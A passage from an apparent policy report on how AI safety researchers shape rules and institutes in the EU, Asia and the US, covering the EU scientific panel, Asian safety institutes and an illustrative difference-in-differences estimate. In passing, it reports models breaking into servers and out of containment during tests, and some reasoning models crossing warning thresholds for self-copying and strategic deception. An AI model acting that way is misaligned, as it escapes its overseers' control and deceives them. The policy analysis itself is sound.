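If the Commission is wrong, the law's largest gap is where safety researchers see the greatest danger. A company could train a model, let it break into someone's servers during a test, decide not to sell it, and argue that the Act had never applied to it. The code partly makes up for this. OpenAI and Anthropic, which both sell other models in Europe, have signed it and so promised to reassess their risks after a serious incident, and the office can ask whether they did.

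### Sixty outside experts

The AI Act gives the office a Scientific Panel of independent experts. The Commission advertised for members in June 2025 and appointed 60 on 1 June 2026, for renewable two-year terms. Members had to be experts in subjects such as testing models, assessing risk or measuring computing power, and could not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one.

The Commission also had to balance nationalities. Each EU country gets between one and three seats, and at least 80% of members must come from the EU or its close partners, such as Norway and Switzerland. Ten members are nationals of other countries, including two Britons, two Americans and two Canadians. The AI Office employs only EU citizens, so the panel can include people the office couldn't hire. In Tech Policy Press' *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, one critic doubted that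 every small country had someone fully prepared for the job, and argued for more people who test models independently.

The count below treats a member of the 60 as coming from the safety field if they lead or work for an AI safety organisation, or have done so in the past. It defines such an organisation in the same way as the count for the International AI Safety Report. It includes only roles that members or their institutions have made public, so the figures are minimums.

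| Background | Members | At least |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety organisations | Markus Anderljung (Centre for the Governance of AI), Yoshua Bengio (LawZero), Miles Brundage (AVERI), Adam Gleave (FAR.AI), Jacob Hilton (Alignment Research Center), Marius Hobbhahn and Charlotte Stix (Apollo Research), Mantas Mazeika (Center for AI Safety), Nicolas Moës (The Future Society), Hjalmar Wijk (METR) | 10 |
| Borderline | Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, José Hernández-Orallo and Lorenzo Pacchiardi (Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Cambridge), Cassidy Nelson (Centre for Long-Term Resilience) | 4 |
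| General computer science | Members of ELLIS, a European network for machine learning | 10 |
| Law or ethics | Céline Castets-Renard, Michèle Finck and Maarten Herbosch (law), Judith Simon (ethics) | 4 |

The Cambridge centre is a borderline case because it studies the effects of AI broadly, from ethics to catastrophe. The University of Cambridge announced its three members, and ELLIS announced its ten, some of whom may also belong in another row. Many panel members fit none of these groups, and most of the panel works in universities.

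Safety organisations therefore supplied at least a sixth of the panel, or nearly a quarter with the borderline cases. The true share of safety researchers is higher, because some work at universities. Maksym Andriushchenko, one of three members announced by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, leads an AI safety research group there. Lawyers and ethicists seem to be much rarer, so AlgorithmWatch and others who want the office to put human rights first have few likely allies on the panel. However, technical skills were the main requirement in the call for members, and the Act provides a separate Advisory Forum for civil society and business.

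At least three of the organisations in the first row have taken money from Open Philanthropy: the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Center for AI Safety and LawZero. The Commission made these appointments about three months after MLex questioned the AI Office's links to effective altruism.

The members, most of whom come from other fields, then nominated Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Moës as vice-chair. Ó hÉigeartaigh was the founding director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Moës has led The Future Society. Critics in Washington have labelled people effective altruists over weaker ties than these, but the panel was still content to have the two represent it.

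Moës's appointment also shows a gap in the independence rules, which are strict about ties to AI companies but much less strict about ties to campaigners. The Future Society was one of the groups that asked EU leaders for full enforcement in November. Members serve in a personal capacity and must publish their interests, so the tie is at least visible, but a company facing a fine would probably still bring it up.

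### What the panel can trigger

The panel's strongest tool is the qualified alert, a formal warning that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or is advanced enough to count as a systemic risk. Under the procedure described in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), a simple majority must approve the alert, which must name the provider and give reasons. The Commission can then demand information, evaluate the model or require changes. It can also bring the model under the stricter duties for systemic risk, even if the company used less computing power than the law's threshold.

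A smaller group can start a request for information. A member acting as rapporteur needs the support of a third of the panel, and the AI Office may still refuse the request. Members can also evaluate models for the office.

The ten members from safety organisations cannot reach either threshold alone. A third of the panel is 20 people, and a majority is 31 if everyone votes, so they would have to persuade at least ten colleagues from other fields. That is a reasonable safeguard, and it would make an alert harder to dismiss as the work of a faction.

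The panel's influence so far has come from advice. On 9 October it held a special meeting with Virkkunen to discuss the loss-of-control incidents, monitorability (how well people can follow what a model is doing and why) and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors.

The panel then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The companies had to list every case in which a model had broken out of containment. It isn't public who wrote which question, but the one about models that are harder to monitor closely matches the October agenda. This is good evidence of influence, since the panel's advice went into requests that the companies must answer. But it dates from after July 2026, so the break-ins probably explain why the commissioner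 was so keen to have the advice.

At its next meeting, on 23 November, the panel discussed its first areas of work, which included loss of control, evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation and its social effects, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

Three of the nine people who drafted the code's safety chapter, Bengio, Anderljung and Matthias Samwald, now sit on the panel. They know what each clause was meant to achieve, which should help when a company interprets one in its own favor. But they may find it harder than a newcomer would to admit that a clause doesn't work.

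### The people who do the enforcing

The panel meets occasionally, while the AI Office's staff do the daily work. In a 2026 reply to Parliament, Virkkunen said the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of whom had technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). At the end of July, the Commission announced 38 more people for the office (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks*). In late September, the New York Times still put the safety unit at about 40 people.

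Some of the unit's early recruits came from the safety field. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* names Jan Brauner, the unit's first member of staff, who came from Oxford and RAND, and Friederike Grosse-Holz, who came from AISI. But the office hired slowly, and applications took so long that some candidates accepted other jobs. It offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, a small fraction of what AI companies pay, and its EU citizenship requirement further reduced an already small pool of candidates. By August 2025 AISI had about 250 staff, around 90 of them technical, and at least two people had left the AI Office to join it.

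The EU's AI Office took longest to fill its leadership posts. The safety unit had no head for about 18 months, until Matthieu Delescluse got the job in December 2025. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*, reports that Delescluse has two decades of experience in digital policy, which suggests that the Commission wanted someone who could get decisions through its bureaucracy. The office also searched for more than a year before appointing a lead scientific adviser.

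Britain's AISI can attract experts but can't compel a company to do anything. The EU's AI Office has that power, but it has fewer people who know what to demand. Safety researchers on the panel can supply some of the missing expertise, which makes them more useful to the office than their formal powers imply.

Politicians who support the Act think its enforcement is too weak. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate it, wants the Commission to give the office more money, more experts and political backing. Axel Voss, a German ally of the Commission's president, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

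### Why the Omnibus spared general-purpose models

While the AI Office was preparing to enforce the duties on general-purpose models, the EU postponed another large part of the Act, the high-risk rules, which cover AI used in sensitive areas such as hiring, credit and policing. The Commission's AI Omnibus, a package of changes to the Act, proposed to tie the start date of these rules to the availability of technical standards. According to a Council of the EU document, this was because the standards were late and companies would face higher costs without them.

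The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* reported that negotiations broke down for a time in spring 2026 over machinery and medical devices. The delay still went through, and one of the high-risk duties, which requires certain users of AI to assess its effect on fundamental rights, now applies from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned.

The rules on catastrophic risk went ahead on time, while the people who care most about discrimination have to wait for the rules they want. On its face, this looks like a victory for safety researchers over their rivals.

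The number of companies affected is a bigger reason that the high-risk rules were postponed and the duties on general-purpose models were not. The high-risk rules reach a great many European businesses, including manufacturers with powerful allies in national governments. The code's safety chapter was written for a handful of providers, most of them American, and a politician worried about European competitiveness gains little by exempting OpenAI from a safety report. The duties on general-purpose models had also been in force since August 2025, so postponing them would have meant suspending a law that companies were already following.

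Safety researchers may still have contributed indirectly. The argument for delay was that companies didn't yet have standards telling them how to comply. That argument didn't apply to frontier AI, because Bengio and his colleagues had finished the code a year earlier.

### Does it bind anyone, and does it survive?

The EU's duties on general-purpose models are the most binding rules that safety researchers have had a large part in, and the maximum fine is far higher than under California's SB 53. But the panel can only advise, and so far companies have had to answer letters, not change or withdraw a model. A court may also decide that the law doesn't cover the tests in which this summer's incidents happened.

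The rules have survived two years of lobbying, the Omnibus, and an American letter against the code. They began on the planned date even though President Trump has dismissed existential risk from AI as a "hoax". They haven't yet faced a new Commission or a legal challenge from a company with hundreds of millions of euros at stake. The panel is more vulnerable than the law, because its members' terms end in June 2028, when the Commission will decide whom to keep.

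## What role do safety researchers play in Asia's institutes and rules?

No Asian government has given safety researchers as large a role as they had in Brussels, where they wrote rules that a regulator can now enforce. Singapore, Japan, South Korea, India and China have all set up safety institutes since early 2024, some following the example of Britain's AISI, but officials and local scientists run them. Documented ties to effective altruism are mainly in Singapore and China, mostly among foreigners who helped write joint statements.

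This limits what we can learn from Asia about the harm done by effective altruism's damaged reputation, because we can't measure that harm at an institute that never had ties to the movement.

### Singapore

In May 2024 Singapore made the Digital Trust Centre, an existing centre at Nanyang Technological University, its safety institute. The centre's director, Lam Kwok Yan, is a computer scientist who works on security. The number of staff at the institute is not public.

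The Singapore AI Safety Institute's best-known publication is the Singapore Consensus, a list of the technical problems that AI safety research should tackle first. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), more than 100 people from universities, companies and governments met on 26 April 2025 to agree on it. *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article giving the Singapore government's view, adds that they came from 11 countries.

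A committee of eight scientists wrote a draft, starting from the International AI Safety Report. They circulated it before the conference and revised it after written and spoken comments. The eight were Yoshua Bengio, Tegan Maharaj, Luke Ong, Stuart Russell, Dawn Song, Max Tegmark and two Chinese scholars, Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin. The institute published the paper by Bengio, Maharaj and colleagues on 8 May, and it lists the eight first among its many authors.

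The paper sorts research into three areas. Assessment means measuring what a system can do and how much harm it might cause. Development means building systems that do what their makers intend. Control means watching a system after release and stepping in when it goes wrong. Rivals can agree on a list like this more easily than on rules, because an American laboratory loses little if a Chinese one learns to detect a deceptive model. But because the agreement is limited to research, the paper doesn't include requirements for governments to impose.

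The Consensus has clear ties to the safety field and, through it, to EA funders. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, Siméon Campos of SaferAI and Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute all helped write it. Open Philanthropy has funded the Center for AI Safety and FAR.AI, a research non-profit in California that lists the Consensus among its own research publications. Two and a half years after FTX collapsed, the government of Singapore was willing to put its name on a document that people with these ties had helped write.

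The effects of the Consensus are harder to identify. The institute calls it a "living document" and still welcomes comments. In 2026 the institute wrote a paper on how to test a whole AI system, with its tools and users, instead of the model alone. The paper fits the Consensus's assessment area, but an institute that tests AI would probably have written it anyway. Singapore relies on guidance and tools for companies and has no law comparable to the EU's duties on frontier AI.

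### Japan's institute

Japan founded its institute, J-AISI, in February 2024, after an instruction from Fumio Kishida, then prime minister. Twelve ministries and agencies take part, along with five research bodies, and the secretariat is housed in a government technology agency, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026). Its executive director, Akiko Murakami, worked at IBM Japan for two decades and is still chief data officer of the insurance group Sompo. Murakami's published career history includes no post in an EA organisation.

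J-AISI has mostly written guides for companies on data quality, incident response, and "red teaming", which means attacking your own system to find its weaknesses.

The Japanese government is unusually frank about J-AISI's limits. The Cabinet Office's plan for strengthening the institute, *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (April 2026), reported that J-AISI couldn't build its own evaluation tools or carry out evaluations. It relied on work by national research institutes and had recently begun to pay private companies such as NEC. It didn't check models for hidden back doors or attempts to sway users' opinions. The Cabinet Office blamed a shortage of people and money. J-AISI had 31 staff, some of whom also had other jobs, while AISI had more than 200.

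Four months earlier, on 19 December 2025, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had ordered ministers to aim for 200 staff, "on a par with Britain". The governing party's digital committee wanted developers worldwide to bring their frontier models to J-AISI for testing before release. The government provided ¥8.8 billion for the expansion, a little under half of what Britain initially gave its taskforce. But the Cabinet Office plans to reach only 60 staff in the first year and 100 by the third, so the prime minister's target looks distant.

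This is a real gain for the idea of government testing, and it came before the break-ins of summer 2026. The reasons were mostly national. Under the plan, J-AISI's purpose is to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. Safety matters in this account because people won't buy products they don't trust.

American AI companies have a more visible connection with J-AISI than the safety movement does. In October 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Takaichi, and J-AISI signed an agreement with the company to share information on evaluations and develop tests together. Amodei's early role in effective altruism evidently didn't prevent either. But Takaichi also said at the meeting that she hoped for more investment in Japan, which probably better explains her interest.

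### Japan's law without penalties

Japan's parliament passed its AI law on 28 May 2025. The law sets out principles and imposes no monetary penalties, according to the law firm White & Case's *Japan’s first AI legislation becomes law*. The government can investigate an AI company and give it guidance or advice, but the law gives officials no further powers if the company ignores the advice.

A law like this relies on companies caring about their standing with ministries and customers. That may work for a Japanese manufacturer that deals with the same officials every year, but it is less clear why it would work for an AI lab in San Francisco.

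Japan's government began to doubt it too. *Japan’s Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), a Cabinet Office document dated 14 July, still aimed to make Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world" and to encourage voluntary steps. But it also committed the government to keep reviewing the AI law in response to "highly capable frontier AI", and warned that AI agents might find security flaws and carry out attacks on their own.

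In November a Japanese government panel outlined a bill that would require providers of advanced AI to take measures against cyberattacks and report serious incidents, according to *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026), a Jiji news agency report published by Tuoi Tre News. The government could make recommendations, issue orders, and punish a company that disobeyed an order. The drafters apparently had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind.

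An earlier outline, from 18 November, was more specific about which models the duties would cover. 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026) describes them as high-performance AI that people could misuse for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The duties would also apply to foreign companies. The government would still seek cooperation first, and penalties would apply only to a company that failed to report or defied an order.

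Jiji's account focuses on cyberattacks. Sina's *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026), citing Kyodo, adds that the government wants to deal with AI that goes out of control. If the final bill includes this, Japanese law will contain one of the safety field's most distinctive ideas. The bill hasn't reached parliament yet, and the summer's attacks are enough to explain it.

Japan remains cautious about international AI rules. At an international meeting in France in November, Prime Minister Takaichi called for closer cooperation on AI safety but did not sign the final document (Ziegler (2026), in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*).

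### South Korea

South Korea opened its safety institute in November 2024 inside a state laboratory, the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute. Its first head was Kim Myuhng-joo, a professor of information security, and the plan was for about 30 staff. The AI Basic Act, which parliament passed that December, gave the institute a legal basis, according to the US International Trade Administration's *South Korea Artificial Intelligence (AI) Basic Act*.

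The act took effect on 22 January 2026. The EU's duties on the most capable models had applied since the previous August, so Korean officials' description of the act's frontier AI duties as a world first (Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*) is true only if the comparison is limited to individual countries.

The duties apply to "high-performance AI", which means a system whose training took at least 10^26 floating-point operations in total. The law firm behind Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026) summarises what the government can require of the operator of such a system:

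- a plan for managing risks throughout the system's life;
- measures to protect users;
- a report to the government on how it has carried these out.

The Korean ministry took the number from abroad, citing regulatory trends in other countries when it explained its decree and giving the American standard of 10^26 as its example. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had required developers to report on models above that level, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, eight months before the ministry published its draft decree. California's SB 53 also uses 10^26.

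Safety researchers may therefore have had an indirect influence on Korean law. RAND, whose chief executive American critics linked to effective altruism, had advised on Biden's order. It isn't publicly known who chose the figure, so safety researchers may have had no part in it. If they did, an idea that critics in Washington associated with the movement reached Seoul as ordinary American regulation, and Korean officials had no particular reason to ask who had thought of it.

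The threshold is a rough tool. It is ten times the EU's, so it covers fewer models, and a company that finds a way to train a dangerous model with less compute could stay below it. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), from a think tank sympathetic to industry, calls compute thresholds "blunt" and recommends that regulators look at how systems perform instead. Many safety researchers would agree with part of this. They have asked for a capability threshold, while the Korean figure is used only to determine who has to write a plan.

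The penalties are small as well. AlgeriaTech's *What the Law Actually Says* puts the maximum fine at 30 million won (about $20,000) per violation and reports that the government won't impose fines until 22 January 2027. Until then, it can still inspect companies, order corrections and suspend a service it considers a threat to safety. A suspension is more likely than a fine to worry a large company.

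Still, the ministry rejected calls to suspend the duties while it finished the decree (Yoo (2025), in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*). The duties also survived a change of president in June 2025.

### India

India announced its safety institute at the end of January 2025 as part of the government's programme to build up the country's AI industry, along with more than 18,000 graphics processors for Indian developers. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) describes a "hub and spoke" model, in which universities, research bodies and companies join a central hub and take on projects.

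The institute's size is hard to state because the spokes carry out most of its work. It has not been prominent. Before the Delhi summit of February 2026, the Atlantic Council noted that the institute was missing from the agenda, although "Safe and Trusted AI" was one of the summit's themes.

Indian officials prefer to talk about a "techno-legal" approach, which means building legal requirements into the technology. AI Spectrum India's *India charts techno-legal path for responsible AI governance* lists the participants in an official round table on the subject. The government's principal scientific adviser, Ajay Kumar Sood, chaired it, and the others included civil servants, professors from Indian institutes of technology, a specialist in communications law and founders of Indian companies. None of them came from an organisation that works mainly on severe risks from advanced AI.

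So there was little influence for effective altruism's scandals to damage. In a Carnegie Endowment study of Chinese AI safety, Singer, Elmgren and Guest point out that when India announced its institute, officials didn't mention that advanced AI might become difficult to control. A year later, in a foreword to Bengio's report, the information technology minister went further than the announcement had by praising capability thresholds.

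### China's association of institutes

China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) in February 2025, at an event alongside the Paris summit. The fullest account of it is *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). CnAISDA is a coalition rather than a new agency, and its founders include Tsinghua and Peking universities, Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and two research bodies under the industry ministry. Its address and telephone number are at Tsinghua.

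In 2025 CnAISDA's main job was to represent China abroad, especially to other countries' safety institutes, and to advise the government. It didn't test frontier models itself, although several of its members did. Its exact relationship with the government is unclear. This arrangement suits Beijing, which can take part in international discussions without choosing one institution over another or restraining its own developers.

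Three of its leading figures are also some of China's best-known voices on catastrophic risk:

- Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that without action "we are going to be eliminated" by AI.
- Xue Lan, an adviser to China's cabinet, co-wrote an article in *Science* with Bengio and others that warned of an irreversible loss of control.
- Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, warned the UN Security Council about extinction, as MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) recalls.

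The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants an international halt to the race towards superintelligence, so it has a reason to look for encouraging signs in China. But the quotations are public and come from senior people.

CnAISDA was still active in July 2026, when it organised an evening workshop in Shanghai for more than 70 Chinese and foreign guests. There, Yao named misuse, "long-horizon loss of control" and "cognitive erosion" as the three main risks of frontier AI (Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026)). The day before, China had launched a competitor to CnAISDA in Shanghai, a world organisation with 29 founding members, according to Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026). The newsletter Geopolitechs'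 *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* had predicted that this organisation would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety. Its members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Ethiopia, and many of them care more about access to AI than about losing control of it.

### Concordia AI and the dialogues

Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on severe risks, is the Chinese group most like the safety organisations of London and Berkeley. One of its staff, Kwan Yee Ng, helped write the first International AI Safety Report. Its founder, Brian Tse, has spoken about cooperation between China and the West at EA Global, the effective altruism movement's conference. This is a documented tie to the movement, but it doesn't show that he is an effective altruist.

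In July 2025 Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. Under the framework, developers should set two kinds of threshold for each danger, a "yellow line" that serves as an early warning and a "red line" that marks an unacceptable level of risk. As under the EU code, they should then test their models and, if necessary, add safeguards or hold back.

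When the laboratory tested recent models this way, none crossed a red line. Some reasoning models crossed yellow lines for copying themselves or for strategic deception, and most models crossed the one for persuasion. The Chinese framework is voluntary, but a leading domestic laboratory helped write it, which should make it easier for other Chinese developers to accept.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring senior Chinese and Western scientists together in private, and each meeting ends with a short joint statement. Yao is one of the main conveners. The first statement, in Oxford in October 2023, called for coordinated action against uncontrolled frontier AI. The second, in Beijing in March 2024, proposed red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval. FAR.AI, which has EA funding, helped to organise the early meetings.

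At the Shanghai AI conference in July 2025, prominent Chinese scientists signed another of these statements, the "Shanghai Consensus". Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that Zheng Nanning warned at the same conference that self-improving AI could escape human control. Zheng had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, and an adviser with that access can do more to spread an idea than any joint statement can.

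Foreign safety researchers also have a place in programmes closer to the state. The World Internet Conference's *Leads of AI Safety and Governance Promotion Program* (2025) lists Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who now chairs the EU's scientific panel. The conference is a Chinese-led body whose members include large state companies. In March 2026 its AI committee, under Zeng Yi, was drafting a report on frontier risks (World Internet Conference, 2026).

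### Loss of control in Chinese official documents

In 2021 an expert committee under China's science ministry, with Xue Lan as chair, published ethical norms under which developers should "ensure that AI is always under human control". The binding rules that followed mostly address other concerns. The 2023 regulation on generative AI, for example, requires safety assessments, but mainly to stop politically sensitive output.

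The language became more specific in September 2025, when a standards committee under the internet regulator issued an upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework that made preventing loss of control one of its principles. The framework guides companies but isn't a law.

On 17 July 2026, President Xi Jinping used the phrase in a speech to the Shanghai conference. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of comments from specialists, Rebecca Arcesati calls this Xi's first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI. OpenAI didn't disclose the attack on Hugging Face until four days later, so the speech wasn't a response to that disclosure.

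Arcesati also warns against reading too much into it. In Chinese policy, "control" can mean the party's political control, protection against hackers, or a preference for domestic technology. An essay published the day before in the party's main theory journal had used human control broadly, to include people's judgment and power in a world full of AI. That worry is reasonable, but it is different from the worry that a model will resist correction.

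Xiaomeng Lu, another contributor, thinks the change has to do with China's own progress. Officials could treat the dangers of frontier AI as distant while Chinese models were behind. Now the models are close to the frontier, so the dangers are nearer, and a country that wants to lead has to discuss them. China still places only modest requirements on the models themselves.

Safety researchers may have influenced China's government. Singer and colleagues thought in 2025 that an earlier speech by Xi showed signs of the CnAISDA group's influence. But they also thought the government put growth first and backed CnAISDA mainly to take part in global discussions.

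### The network of institutes

Singapore, Japan and South Korea also work through an international network of safety institutes, which began in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 with ten members. The other seven were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, Britain and the United States (ISED's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024)). The network left out China, and India hasn't joined.

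In December 2025 the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says the new focus reflects long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name also omits "safety", a word that Britain and the United States had already removed from their institutes' names. The United States has stayed a member, so the change may have been a small concession to keep it in the network.

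The network's members have tested models together, with Japan leading this work. One exercise checked whether models' safeguards held up in ten languages, which matters in Asia because companies test most thoroughly in English. In a July 2025 exercise on AI agents, Singapore's institute led the tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and AISI led those for hacking. The aim was to find out how to test agents, not to rank them. This work is useful, but it gives no institute the right to see a model that a company wants to withhold.

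In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first guide to best practice for evaluators who work outside the AI companies (UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026)). The guide explains how to choose tests, compare results and draw out what a model can really do. So although the network now has a blander name, it still promotes outside testing.

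### Was the movement ever involved?

In Japan, South Korea and India, effective altruism has no documented role in founding or running the institutes. Ministries created them after the Bletchley summit for industrial, security and diplomatic reasons. Safety researchers in London had some indirect influence, since Japan's plan uses the UK's AISI as its benchmark. But nobody there had to decide whether to keep listening to the movement after FTX collapsed, so these three countries offer no evidence that its influence persisted.

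Singapore is better evidence. In 2025 its government invited people from organisations with EA funding to help set research priorities, and it published the result under the country's name. But they were a minority of the more than 100 participants, and the document is not binding, so the government could have invited them at little risk even if it had doubts about them.

China is the hardest case to classify. Chinese scientists were worried about catastrophic risk by the late 2010s, and the state had its own reasons to want an institute. But outsiders with EA ties also contributed. The Center for AI Safety published the 2023 statement on extinction that Zeng Yi and other Chinese experts signed, and FAR.AI helped with the dialogues. Singer and colleagues think statements and meetings like these helped make AI safety a respectable subject in Beijing.

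These contacts continued after both scandals, but that doesn't suggest that Chinese officials considered effective altruism's reputation and decided to overlook it. An official suspicious of FAR.AI would probably object first that it is American.

The answers to the five questions therefore describe safety ideas in general more than the fortunes of EA-linked researchers:

| Question | Singapore | Japan | South Korea | India | China |
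|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do safety researchers hold posts or advisory seats? | Yes, on the 2025 conference's committee | Few known; an insurance executive heads the institute | Few known; a security professor was its first head | None known | Yes; Yao, Xue and Zeng have official or advisory roles |
| Do they write the text? | Yes, for the Consensus | Officials and government panels do | The ministry wrote the decree | Officials and local academics do | In part, for ethical norms and a voluntary framework |
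| Do their ideas appear in it? | Yes, as research priorities | Testing, and perhaps loss of control in the planned bill | Partly; a compute threshold, but no capability threshold | Hardly at all in the institute's plans | Yes; loss of control and, in the voluntary framework, capability thresholds |
| Does it bind anyone? | No | Not yet; the planned bill has penalties | Yes, with small fines from 2027 | No | Mostly not, for severe risks |
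| Does it survive? | Nobody has tried to remove it | Yes; the institute is growing under a new prime minister | Yes, through a change of president and calls for delay | Too early to judge | So far, though CnAISDA has a new rival |

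## Can the difference between countries be put down to reputation?

Effective altruism's damaged reputation may explain some of the difference between the United States and other places, but the change of government in Washington fits the timing better. Japan, South Korea and India never had much EA-linked influence to lose, so the comparison has to rely on the United States, Britain and the EU.

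### The argument in four premises

Anyone who blames the stigma for the whole difference has to believe four things:

1. The effective altruism label was heavier in the United States than elsewhere.
2. The researchers and their proposals were otherwise alike.
3. Their influence fell in the United States and held up elsewhere.
4. Nothing else explains the gap.

The premise that the effective altruism label does more damage in the United States than elsewhere is well supported only from October 2025, when David Sacks began attacking the movement from inside the White House. Two years earlier, reporters in London and Washington had been about equally suspicious of it. By September 2026 much of the administration had joined Sacks. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism".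 Nolan and Forlini report that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to push the military around. No minister in London or commissioner in Brussels seems to have said anything similar.

These attacks came just after several leaders of AI companies had called for slower development, so officials may use the label most when safety researchers' ideas are gaining influence. If so, attacks and influence will tend to rise together, and a simple comparison could make the stigma look harmless when it isn't.

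The researchers in California and Brussels were sometimes the same people, but they were asking for different things in each place. California's SB 1047 would have created new duties and barred some model releases, while the drafters of the code in Brussels were filling in the details of an existing law.

Whether influence fell in the United States depends on the level of government. Federal policy became much less welcoming to safety researchers, though the change was smaller than the speeches suggest. The German Marshall Fund points to two White House budget office memos that require human oversight and risk management when federal agencies use "high-impact AI", in language close to President Biden's. California and New York passed laws on frontier AI. In Britain, safety researchers kept their posts but never got the law that Labour had promised.

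That leaves the claim that nothing else explains the gap, which is the weakest of the four.

### Difference-in-differences

Economists often use a method called difference-in-differences for this kind of question. Suppose a town raises its bus fares and loses 10% of its passengers, while a neighbouring town keeps its fares the same and loses 6%, perhaps because petrol became cheaper. The fare rise then accounts for only 4 percentage points of the first town's loss.

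For safety researchers' influence, the sum is:

Effect of the stigma = (US after − US before) − (elsewhere after − elsewhere before)

Subtracting the change elsewhere removes the effect of anything that affected every country, such as the release of ChatGPT. But the method works only if influence in the United States and elsewhere would have changed by the same amount without the stigma. If the town with the higher fares also lost its largest factory that year, the estimated effect of the fares would wrongly include passengers who stopped travelling because they had lost their jobs.

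The numbers can come from scoring the answers to the five questions about influence. The scores below are rough judgments to illustrate the method, not measurements. A score of 2 means yes, 1 means partly or not yet tested, and 0 means no or nothing documented. "Before" is December 2024, after both of the movement's scandals but before Donald Trump returned to office. "After" is June 2026, just before the public learned of the AI break-ins.

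| Question (illustrative scores, before → after) | US federal policy | Britain | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do safety researchers hold posts or advisory seats? | 2 → 0 | 2 → 2 | 2 → 2 |
| Do they write the text? | 1 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 2 → 2 |
| Do their ideas appear in it? | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 2 |
| Does it bind anyone? | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 2 |
| Does it survive? | 1 → 1 | 2 → 2 | 1 → 1 |
| Total | 6 → 2 | 6 → 6 | 7 → 9 |

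The US total falls by 4. Britain's doesn't change and the EU's rises by 2, so the average change elsewhere is +1. The estimated effect of reputation is −4 − (+1) = −5, which looks very large because it is half of the ten-point scale.

The result depends heavily on two decisions about what to count. The table leaves out the frontier AI bill that Labour promised but did not deliver, because Britain had no such law at either date. But the promise could reasonably have earned Britain 1 point for binding force in 2024. Britain would have lost that point by 2026, and should also lose one for survival. Its total then falls from 7 to 5, and the average change outside the United States becomes zero.

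The table also leaves out the American states. If the United States were given the higher of its federal and state scores on each question, its 2024 scores would stay the same, because Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. For 2026, SB 53 would raise the score for binding force from 0 to 2 and add a point for writing the text, although safety researchers' part in writing it is uncertain. The American total would then fall only from 6 in 2024 to 5 in 2026.

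| What the illustrative scores count | US change | Average change elsewhere | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal policy only, without Britain's missing bill | −4 | +1 | −5 |
| Federal policy only, with the missing bill as a loss | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| Federal and state policy, without the missing bill | −1 | +1 | −2 |
| Federal and state policy, with the missing bill as a loss | −1 | 0 | −1 |

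All four versions are defensible, and the largest estimate is five times the smallest. The totals also give a committee seat the same weight as a binding law, which is hard to justify.

### When the gap opened

The choice of dates matters even more. In the two years after FTX collapsed in November 2022, safety researchers gained influence in both Washington and London. In Washington, they got fellows into Senate offices, had a part in Biden's executive order and took a senior post at the US AI Safety Institute, while Britain created a taskforce and then an institute. If the collapse did the damage, a gap between the two capitals should have opened in those years. Safety researchers might have done better without the scandal, but there is no sign that it hurt them more in Washington than in London.

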